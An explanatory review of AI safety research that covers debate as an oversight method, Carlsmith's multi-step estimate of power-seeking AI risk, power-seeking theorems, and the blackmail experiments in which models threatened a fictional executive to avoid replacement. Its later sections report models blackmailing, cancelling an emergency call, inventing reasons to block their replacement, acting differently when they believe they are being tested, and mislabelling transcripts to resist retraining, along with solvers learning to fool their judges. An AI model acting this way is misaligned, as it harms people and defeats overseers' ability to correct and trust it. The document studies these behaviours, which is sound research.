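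This theorem does not yet provide a working system. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and doesn't need much more computing power than Alice, but it constructs him by a procedure that requires the true answers at every stage, so nobody could run it. Training would have to find him some other way. The limit on his computing power also grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so Alice can present only a few at a time. The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. Ord and colleagues had this sort of flaw in mind when they counted mistakes in the argument as part of the risk.

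The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then simplified the game in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Their example is a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says that 66 do, she can be wrong about the majority only if she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. In that case, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and catch her about a quarter of the time. If she says that 50 do, a single bad paper overturns the result, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it. Bob may therefore object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, so he never needs to know which subclaims are false.

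With a ρ of 4 and three levels of subclaims, Bob exposes a lie in at least one debate out of 64. If each claim split into 99 subclaims at every level, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 claims. Unlike the 2025 guarantee, this one holds for every question, not just on average.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can ask people questions but can't use any knowledge of how they reach their answers. If one false step in a thousand can ruin an argument, someone has to make roughly a thousand checks. Barnes and Christiano had suspected this after watching people argue about physics. Some form of stability is therefore necessary unless researchers can use knowledge of how people make judgements, and Li and colleagues doubt that they could "read the code" behind human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate*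 (2026) does without the second debater but has a similar restriction. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method works if the computation can tolerate some wrong answers or if the answers follow a simple algebraic pattern.

Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one wrong step can invalidate them. But software can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest using such software for the mathematics and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

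### What a developer would still have to show

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how a developer could use debate training to argue that an AI system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues wrote it at the UK AI Security Institute, with prover-estimator debate in mind. Their hypothetical system does AI research in its developer's offline data centre. The worry is that it might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The system runs for perhaps twelve hours and produces a research paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. Debate training continues while the system is in use.

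The safety case depends on four claims, all of which need more support.

| Claim | What is still missing |
|---|---|
| The system has learned to play the debate game nearly as well as possible. | A way to tell whether it is avoiding some winning moves so that training won't reinforce them |
| A system that plays well gives mostly correct answers. | Evidence that the relevant questions have stable arguments, and that judges don't make systematic errors |
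| The error rate will stay low while the system is in use. | Evidence that the developer retrains the system often enough and updates every copy |
| A few errors can't cause serious harm. | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and evidence that separate runs can't coordinate |

Buhl and colleagues deliberately leave the space for evidence of stability blank. They also note that prover-estimator debate may miss an argument that uses one word in two senses, which cross-examination was designed to catch. They conclude that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques".

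The proofs by Li and colleagues strengthen the second claim by showing how to avoid obfuscation when stable arguments exist, but they don't show how often such arguments exist. Buhl and colleagues worry that AI research may be a hard case, because a good researcher's sense of what to try next may not break down into steps that anyone can defend.

Evidence about judges is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific topics, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't improve when people instead questioned a single AI system that argued for one side. Debate helped these judges, many of whom had started with a false belief, but they still did only slightly better than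 guessing. Their remaining mistakes matter more if they are consistent, because a system can learn to exploit consistent mistakes during training, while random ones should average out.

The safety case also relies on AI models to imitate human judges, because people don't have time to judge every debate. Carro and colleagues found that debate gave most weaker AI judges no comparable benefit. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helps a weaker AI judge in coding, logic and mathematics, but only if the judge is already capable enough. Some of the judges that didn't benefit summarised the critic's reasoning instead of engaging with it.

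*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate still works when a model is being trained to win. One copy of a Google model solved mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged. Without the critic, the solver soon learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong answers, and its accuracy fell. The judge stayed about as reliable as before when the critic was included. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

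This supports the first claim, but only if the game is carefully balanced. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting objections to 150 words. They think debate training probably leads to fooling the judge by default. Their debates had only a few turns and didn't break claims into subclaims, so they didn't test obfuscated arguments or stability.

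The fourth claim could be false even if every verdict were correct. Holland and colleagues point out that debaters can choose which facts to mention and how to frame them, and may influence the judge in ways unrelated to the verdict.

A newer objection concerns how the 2018 theorem set up the problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI system's advantage over people probably comes less from computing power than from facts it has learned about the world. A system may know something from seeing millions of examples, and may have no chain of reasoning to show a judge. Barnes and Christiano had already mentioned this kind of knowledge in 2020, and said that debate was designed for knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning.

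Their own challenge left the theorem true but removed much of the reason to expect honesty from debaters that people can build. It also led researchers to replace the assumption of unlimited computing power with conditions that real arguments can meet. In the newest version, Bob checks one of those conditions himself by calculating how sensitive Alice's argument is before he decides what to dispute.

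## Arguments built from many conditional steps

The best-known argument that people could permanently lose power to AI has six steps. Joseph Carlsmith, who set it out while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely each step was and multiplied the estimates. Critics have disputed individual steps, the multiplication, and an assumption that several steps seem to share.

### Six premises

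In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they would gain from having power over people. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Each premise in the table is conditional on all the ones above it.

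| By 2070: | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total. | 65% | 14% |
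| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He warned that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that trying low and high values for each premise gave answers from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

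He also regards the product as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the six premises are false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

### What "conditional on the earlier steps" demands

The 40% in the fifth row is the chance that AI will disempower humanity if companies have already deployed misaligned APS systems and those systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, not the overall chance of disempowerment. Carlsmith thinks such a world would be in serious trouble but might still recover.

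For three steps, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

This is always true. People go wrong when they replace P(B|A) with P(B), which is valid only if learning that A happened wouldn't change the probability of B.

Suppose an argument has six steps, and the probability of each depends on whether AI developers are careless or careful. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if they are careless and a 10% chance if they are careful. The two cases are equally likely, so each step considered alone has a 50% chance. Multiplying 50% by itself six times gives 1.6%. But if developers are careless, all six steps happen 53% of the time, and if they are careful, almost never. The probability that all six happen is therefore about 27%, seventeen times the 1.6% estimate.

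The conditional estimates account for this. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, developers are probably careless, so the second step has an 82% chance. If all the earlier steps happen, the chance is 89% for the third step and almost 90% for each later one.

Treating the two steps as independent can also lead someone to overestimate the risk, because developers might hesitate to deploy anything if alignment proved obviously hard.

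The same rule applies as events unfold. Someone who now considers Carlsmith's first two premises settled can drop them from the calculation, and his other four estimates then multiply to 9.9%. That person should also reconsider those four estimates, because how the first two premises came true may be a reason to change them.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. His main example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance and put Trump's overall chance at 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets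 put it at 74%.

Yudkowsky describes three mistakes behind such forecasts. Forecasters multiply probabilities that aren't conditional, or adjust them too little when assuming the earlier steps happened, because imagining a surprise is less persuasive than experiencing one. They overlook other possible ways to reach the same result. They also prefer middling numbers, especially if they have read a lot about overconfidence. The market's 74% required roughly 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, and people tend to find such figures presumptuous.

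Yudkowsky also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied a long list of estimates to find the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work for him. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his estimates were conditional, as a footnote had explained. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a society able to attempt it would probably have very cheap computers. He also didn't think he had left out any serious alternative route to revival. He agreed that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row. But he pointed out that businesses routinely estimate their sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each stage, and that this works better than guessing the total.

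Nate Soares of MIRI applied the charge to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If people give "reasonably uncertain" answers of around 50% for each step, a six-step argument will come out at about 1.6% and a three-step argument at about 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method. His own estimates for a three-step version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

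Carlsmith had tried to guard against this. He included the three-step version himself, which also gave about 5%, and restated the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe, which gave about 95%. A commenter on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought that being 95% sure of avoiding such a disaster was "an awful lot of confidence". Soares pointed out that the restatement doesn't remove the bias. Catastrophe is avoided if any one step fails to happen, so giving each step a middling probability still favours survival.

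Soares suggested also writing an argument in which survival needs several things to go right, such as at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. With his illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be 22.5%. Carlsmith found this helpful but replied that the conclusion depends on whether survival needs all three. People might, for example, solve an easy problem in less than twenty years.

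Carlsmith's main reply was that some claims do require many things to happen. For example, to estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply small probabilities. The skill is in choosing steps that match the structure of the problem, and in making any hidden factor that affects several steps a step of its own. He thought that AI arriving, alignment being a real problem, and people failing to solve it were separate enough to justify at least three steps.

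The method seems to explain little of the gap between 5% and 77%. When Soares estimated all six premises, he got 69%, so doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by only eight points. Most of the gap comes from disagreements about the world. For example, Soares doubts that an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage would stop short of killing everyone. He also expects governments to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with COVID-19. On warnings, Carlsmith mentioned the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. But he had some sympathy with Soares's first point and was considering a higher estimate for his own fifth premise.

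In 2023, a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, also estimated the probabilities of the six premises. Their median estimates multiply to about 0.2%, but their median estimate for the whole argument was 1%. The fallacy would produce this kind of gap, but a group's medians may not multiply to its overall median even when each forecaster's estimates are consistent. The superforecasters gave higher figures than Carlsmith for the first three premises and much lower ones for the rest, including 5% instead of 40% for disempowerment.

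Pessimists can commit the fallacy too. In *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue between two fictional characters, Doomimir says that two dozen things will change once AI systems become too strong to correct, and that people can't get them all right on the first try. Simplicia asks how this differs from the fallacy he has mocked elsewhere. If each of 24 independent problems has a 95% chance of being solved, the chance of solving them all is only 29%. For a 90% chance of solving them all, each would need a 99.6% chance. But the problems may not be independent, since whatever lets a system cope with one change might help it cope with the others.

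A commenter on the dialogue named the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the multiplication rule for probabilities is wrong. The commenter thought the actual mistakes were treating optional steps as required and failing to condition properly. For example, a development team's record should change the estimates for what it does next. A team that noticed its first three problems only after they occurred will probably miss the fourth, while a team that prevented the first three deserves more confidence.

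### Several ways to survive

A critic of an argument like Carlsmith's needs to defeat only one premise. Someone who can show that alignment will be easy can reject the whole 5% estimate, apart from the percentage point or two that Carlsmith would add for other scenarios, without having an opinion about incentives or trillion-dollar disasters. Partly defeating a premise also lowers the total, since halving any one probability halves the product.

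Disproving one step doesn't defeat an argument that has several independent routes to its conclusion. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in four independent ways, each with a 20% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 59%. If a critic proves that one of them is impossible, the chance is still 49%.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* (2025) puts survival in this second position. It starts from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here includes leaving people alive but unable to control their own destiny. The paper describes four ways in which a premise could turn out to be false:

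- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity survives if any one of these four stories is true, so a pessimist has to find problems with all of them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne try to do this, and say that each story's problems are independent of the others'.

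The result is very sensitive to the estimates. If each story has a 50% chance of being true given that the ones before it fail, humanity has a 94% chance of surviving. If each has a 10% chance, this falls to 34%. Soares's warning also applies here, since a cautious reader who assigns 50% to every story will reach an optimistic conclusion. In the 50% case, ruling out one story doubles the chance of destruction, from about 6% to 12.5%, even though the chance of survival only falls from about 94% to 87.5%.

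Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, disputes the case against the third story, about goals. Cappelen and his co-authors expect AI workers to promote some people's welfare over others', which would bring them into conflict with humans. Svarc replies that nation-states do this too, and nobody would take that as a serious reason to expect them to destroy humanity without an account of how, such as through nuclear war. He grants the conflict but challenges the inference that destruction follows. Other writers have tried to explain how it could. Carlsmith's report, for example, discusses how AI systems might pay, deceive or blackmail people into working for them, or use advanced weapons.

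Another part of the case relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that some things, such as power, are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. Svarc answers that this doesn't establish how much power an agent will want. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but more power isn't always better for him. To threaten the survival story, the claim would have to be that for many plausible goals, the best plan is to seek power even if this destroys humanity.

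Cappelen and his co-authors also doubt that existing training methods can give AI systems the right goals, and cite examples of systems that learned the wrong ones. Svarc finds these examples too weak to support the conclusion. In one of them, a model that was supposed to work out a sum kept asking the user an unnecessary question first. The researchers who reported the examples had designed many of them to go wrong, and said the examples provided little information about how often such failures happen in practice.

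Svarc shows at most that these objections don't refute the story, not that it is likely to be true. Defending a single story can still matter a lot, because if powerful AI systems were almost certain to have safe goals, none of the other three stories would need to be true.

### Thermostats, noses and short games of chess

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) looks for gaps in the usual argument and describes what the world might look like if each gap turned out to matter. Readers can then compare these descriptions with what happens.

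One gap concerns what it means for a system to have a goal. A perfect maximiser, which always does whatever best serves its goal, has a reason to control anything that might help. Real systems fall between this and a thermostat. To keep a room at 68 degrees, a slightly better thermostat might open the windows, while a far more goal-directed one might fund research and build a mining empire. Grace suspects that customers would prefer systems closer to the thermostat, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in surprising ways.

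If Grace is right, an AI system might try to make Walmart as profitable as possible, using strategic plans and business forecasts, and never think of manipulating everyone's brains with nanotechnology. Such a system makes plans, so it might well count as an APS system. In that case, her doubt is about whether APS systems would seek power, rather than about Carlsmith's premise about incentives. She also imagined a world in which most demand was for systems that simply turn an input into an output, as the models of 2022 did. That challenge to the premise is weaker now that companies sell many AI agents that carry out long tasks.

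Another gap concerns how close an AI system's values must be to human ones. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile because losing just one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that leaving out the nose would also ruin a picture of a face, but image generators trained on many photographs rarely leave it out. Systems that learn values from examples might likewise end up slightly wrong everywhere instead of missing something vital. People's values also differ, so a small error may be no worse than leaving the future to another person.

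Grace mentions an important exception, which is that training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, in which case its real values could be almost anything. Her comparison with faces therefore eases the worry that training will copy values imperfectly, but not the worry that the system will deceive us.

She also points out that only long-term goals give a system much reason to take over the world. For example, someone who wants to win a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the game raising money for better chess training.

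These objections mostly challenge whether the assumptions are true, and Grace says some of the gaps can probably be filled. But an objection can matter without defeating the whole argument. If her points about values persuaded someone to lower Carlsmith's estimate for the difficulty of alignment from 40% to 10%, and nothing else changed, the total would fall from 5.1% to 1.3%.

### What most goals have in common

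A critic can lower the overall probability more by challenging an assumption that several premises share. Halving one of Carlsmith's estimates halves the overall probability, but halving three of them divides it by eight, from 5.1% to about 0.6%. Instrumental convergence is one candidate, since people use it to argue both that alignment is hard and that misaligned systems will seek power.

Alex Turner, who criticised the builder-breaker game, once tried to make this idea mathematically precise. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study agents that move between states of a simple world. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward.

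Suppose an agent can switch itself off, or stay on and then settle in state A or state B. The rewards for the three outcomes are 1, 2 and 3, in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the highest reward is at A or B, so the best policy is to stay on. If staying on gave access to nine states instead of two, it would be best in 90% of the possible orders.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the options that one action leaves open include a copy of the options that another leaves open, the first action tends to be optimal for more reward functions. They define an agent's power in a state as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, an agent that is off forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a power of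 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. They expect later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to the policies that real systems learn.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that the theorems support an argument like Carlsmith's. The power they concern is the ability to achieve goals, whatever those are, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would have just as much use for it. An agent can also have a use for something without being willing to pursue it by any means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

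He also shows that the counting can easily give the opposite answer. He replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. In the example above, ten such states would make Dreamland the best choice for 10 out of every 12 orders of reward. If this result holds, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is silly, because a clever agent would see that all the sheep are much alike, then counting states was never a good way to predict what the agent would do.

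Thorstad's third objection is about the reward functions themselves. His upbringing didn't choose his values by shuffling them, so he wasn't lucky to turn out as he did just because many rearrangements of those values would make him a criminal. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a mugger. Adding blackmail and murder to the list gives many more such rearrangements.

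### Turner against his own theorems

Turner has since become more critical. He calls himself an expert on irrelevant counting arguments, having written two papers of them. He says he wasted thousands of hours proving power-seeking theorems because he had accepted a mistaken idea about reward.

The mistake, as he sees it, is to think that reinforcement learning, in which developers score a model's attempts and adjust the network accordingly, produces a system that wants a high score. In the mathematics of the usual methods, the score controls how strongly each attempt changes the network. This makes some behaviour more likely in future, but it doesn't follow that the network cares about the score or has any idea of it. (A child whose parents praise her for sharing may come to like sharing, without doing it for the praise.)

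Without that assumption, there is no obvious reason to expect a trained system to resemble an optimal policy for some reward function, let alone for one picked from all possible reward functions. Turner illustrates the general problem with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers to the rest. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would have learned nothing useful, but it learned to add. Turner concludes that counting the possible systems that would scheme or seek power gives no evidence about which systems training will find.

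Some defenders have conceded part of the argument. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed that counting functions proves nothing, but said his own arguments had counted the settings of a network's adjustable numbers or relied on a mathematical preference for simple programs. Many different settings can produce the same behaviour, so a few kinds of system could account for a large share of the settings. Turner replied that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them this way, and that the preference for simple programs has little to do with neural networks.

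Carlsmith replies that his argument doesn't need a maximiser, and his report tries to avoid relying on one. It bases the difficulty of alignment on the fact that developers choose systems that score well without directly controlling or understanding what those systems want. If Turner is right that training a system on a score doesn't make that score its goal, the worry remains, because developers can't give the system the goal they want by writing it into the score either. In the experiment where a model learned to cheat on coding tasks, it also became more misaligned in other ways, which shows that rewarding the wrong behaviour can do harm whether or not the model wants reward. Carlsmith has admitted that the discussion of instrumental convergence was among the weakest parts of his report, but answers that people also seek power when it is easy to get, and that this is dangerous enough.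 He told Soares that assumptions about rational maximisers might be "sneaking in at various points" in his argument, and gave some probability to the whole way of thinking being misguided.

Someone persuaded by an argument against an assumption should mostly change their estimate for the first premise it affects, rather than halve every estimate that the assumption touches. Suppose Turner's argument persuades someone that alignment is probably easier than Carlsmith thought. The next premise assumes that alignment is hard anyway. In that case, something has gone wrong that Turner didn't expect, so his argument is a weaker reason to be optimistic about the later steps.

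Turner's challenge left the theorems true but took away their main use, which was to predict how trained systems will behave. The challenge counts against the idea that ordinary training will produce a power-seeking system by default. Turner doesn't claim that alignment is easy. He still worries that people will build AI agents and give them huge projects, that competition will push companies to automate too many decisions, and that governments will misuse AI.

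## Experiments in invented scenarios: the blackmail tests

Turner concluded that we can learn little about trained systems from theorems about ideal agents. Researchers can study trained systems more directly by putting a model in an invented situation where doing harm would help it, then observing what it does. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere found that AI models would blackmail a fictional executive who was about to replace them. Critics objected that the scenario was contrived and left the models almost no other options.

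### Kyle's secret

In the main scenario, a model plays Alex, an AI system that reads and sends email at an invented company, Summit Bridge. Alex's instructions are to promote American industry. The emails reveal that the company is adopting a global outlook, that an executive named Kyle will soon wipe Alex and install a different model, and that Kyle is having an affair. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary of the study, the scenario also discourages milder responses, because the company's decision-makers are unavailable and writing to them wouldn't change their minds.

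Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models, seven of them versions of Claude and the rest from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. They counted a run as blackmail only if another AI model classified it as a blackmail attempt and the email passed an automatic check of its address and wording. All 16 models blackmailed Kyle in at least some runs.

In a second scenario, Kyle is trapped in a dangerously hot server room with too little oxygen, and the model can cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models in this test cancelled it more than half the time, though Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. The programmer Simon Willison reprinted the rates, each based on 100 runs, in a blog post named after the study, *Agentic Misalignment*.

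| Model | Blackmailed Kyle | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal and whether anyone threatened to replace the model. Either the conflict or the threat was enough to produce harmful behaviour. When both were absent, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

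The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. Lynch, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, commented that models seem to behave worse when they think nobody is watching. That may be right, but the researchers sorted these runs by what the model wrote and didn't control what it concluded. A model already heading towards blackmail might, for example, be more likely to write that the situation is real.

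### "Deeply, offensively unserious"

The researchers themselves had said that the scenario was contrived. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quotes them as saying they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". Lynch said that he had worked through hundreds of prompts before Claude resorted to blackmail, adding details such as the unreachable chief executive and the looming deadline. The researchers also warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model may use the affair because the story mentions it, just as a theatre audience expects a gun on the wall to go off.

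The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist nevertheless called the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work". The main objection was that the study had no clear threat model. It didn't explain what real situation would give a model emails like these, or whether the model's response would do any harm. Wyatt Walls reported a test suggesting that the self-preservation came from a single line instructing the model to consider its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". 1a3orn mocked the researchers for hinting at the behavior they wanted and then being impressed when the model produced it.

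Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the study was an existence proof, a search for situations in which a model does something terrible that nobody told it to do, despite its safety training. Anthropic had tried to train Claude not to blackmail people even in far-fetched situations, so the result showed that the training had failed. Hubinger thought it quite likely that the model was only continuing what looked like a piece of fiction, but he didn't see this as an excuse, because Anthropic doesn't want a model that will blackmail people whenever its situation resembles a story.

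This is a good answer to anyone who says the study shows nothing, but the study had another purpose. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people". A policymaker who remembers only the 96% figure could easily mistake it for the risk of using the product.

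### Washoe and the water bird

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a broader criticism of research on scheming. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The gorilla Koko learned over a thousand signs. Researchers who had raised the animals almost as their own children collected the most impressive examples, but didn't work out how often combinations like "water bird" would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with his chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and the recordings showed that his trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

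Summerfield and colleagues see four of the same faults in work on scheming:

- It relies on anecdotes. In a famous one, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.
- Many studies have no proper control condition. One reported that models can deliberately underperform, but it had instructed or trained them to do so.
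- Researchers don't say in advance what would count as scheming and what would count as following instructions.
- They describe models as "pretending" or "willing" when a duller description would fit.

Summerfield and colleagues illustrate the third fault with a model that is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if the model wavered between the two, but Summerfield and colleagues think some frightening results have the same structure, with a menacing story in place of the desserts. In 2025, researchers disputed whether ambiguous instructions explained why some models had appeared to resist being shut down.

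Some of these criticisms don't apply to the blackmail study, which reported rates over many runs and had a control condition. In the control, where nothing threatened the model or its goal, the blackmail almost disappeared. But the criticism that the researchers shaped the scenario until it produced blackmail does apply. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the scenario reveals little about how inclined models are to do such things, because nobody knows whether they would behave the same way in a less contrived setting.

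They also consider the reply that anecdotes are enough when the worry is about worst cases. They accept that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, but say that only repeated tests can distinguish a tendency from a fluke. For example, if a tennis player wrongly calls one serve out, we can't tell whether the player is cheating or made a mistake.

### Possible, frequent or lasting

The two sides were partly arguing about different conclusions. The study might show that models can resort to blackmail, that they will often do so in ordinary use, or that they have a stable goal, such as staying in operation, that they would pursue in many situations.

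The realism objection barely affects the claim that blackmail is possible, because one clear case would prove it and the study had hundreds. Objecting that a real company would have had somebody else to email is like telling Scott Alexander that the traveller's organs wouldn't match. The claim should still specify the models and set-up it covers.

The objection seriously weakens any claim about frequency. The 96% is the rate of blackmail in a situation the researchers built to produce it. If one AI office assistant in 100,000 were ever in such a situation, that rate would add about one case of blackmail per 100,000 assistants. The researchers didn't estimate how common such situations are, or how models behave in other situations. This is a challenge to relevance, and the researchers agreed with it. In 2025 they knew of no such behaviour in real use.

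By 2026, at least one real case looked similar. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer rejected an AI agent's contribution to a software project, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The case makes the danger harder to dismiss as fiction, but it doesn't show how often this happens either.

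The claim about a stable goal is the weakest, because it doesn't follow even if the blackmail was exactly what it appeared to be. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. Later work at Anthropic supports something close to this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, with hardly any examples of a model acting through tools such as email. Faced with Kyle, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI character in such a story might do. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and a lasting desire to survive shouldn't depend so heavily on a name.

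The blackmail would harm Kyle equally whether the model was playing a role or pursuing a stable goal, but the difference affects what developers should do next. They might fix a badly learned role by teaching the model a better one, whereas a model with a stable goal might find new ways to pursue it or hide it during training.

### Rewriting the scenario

The objection that a scenario is unrealistic is hard to answer, because every scenario is unrealistic in some way. It is more useful when a critic says which feature produced the result and predicts what will happen without it. Someone can then remove that feature and run the test again.

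Nostalgebraist made new versions of the scenario in which the company was only switching one product feature from Claude to an OpenAI model, and most of the staff behaved professionally. If the odd details had caused the misbehaviour, it should have gone away. But Claude Opus 4 accepted the change in only about half of 30 runs. Although it blackmailed the executive just once, it often told other employees about the affair or invented technical reasons to stop the switch. Nostalgebraist found this more alarming than the original result.

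Next, nostalgebraist deleted the line that Walls had pointed to. In one of the new versions, the model then showed no signs of self-preservation in any of ten runs. In the original scenario, the blackmail continued, as Lynch had said it would. So the line mattered a great deal in the more realistic setting, while the other pressures in the original scenario were enough to produce blackmail without it. Neither side had predicted this, and it is a practical warning to developers that an instruction that looks harmless can affect a model's behavior.

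Researchers can also turn the complaint about limited options into an experimental condition. In one of their 2026 experiments, Lynch and colleagues asked models to grade transcripts in which another AI system had refused an order on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the instructions said that this label would be used to train future models out of refusing, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When the instructions said that the label "compliant" would be used that way instead, it gave the wrong label to the same transcripts 17% of the time.

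These models had only two labels to choose from, so a critic could say that the researchers had again given them too few options. Lynch and colleagues therefore added a third label, "decline to label".

| Model | Wrong label, two options | Wrong label, with the option to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 27% |

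The lack of options explains most of the wrong labels but not all of them. The rest are better evidence of something like a goal than the blackmail was, because the models had an easy, honest alternative and because the wrong answers depended on what the label would be used for. But this evidence comes from a narrow set of cases, since the researchers had chosen transcripts about subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, such as mass surveillance.

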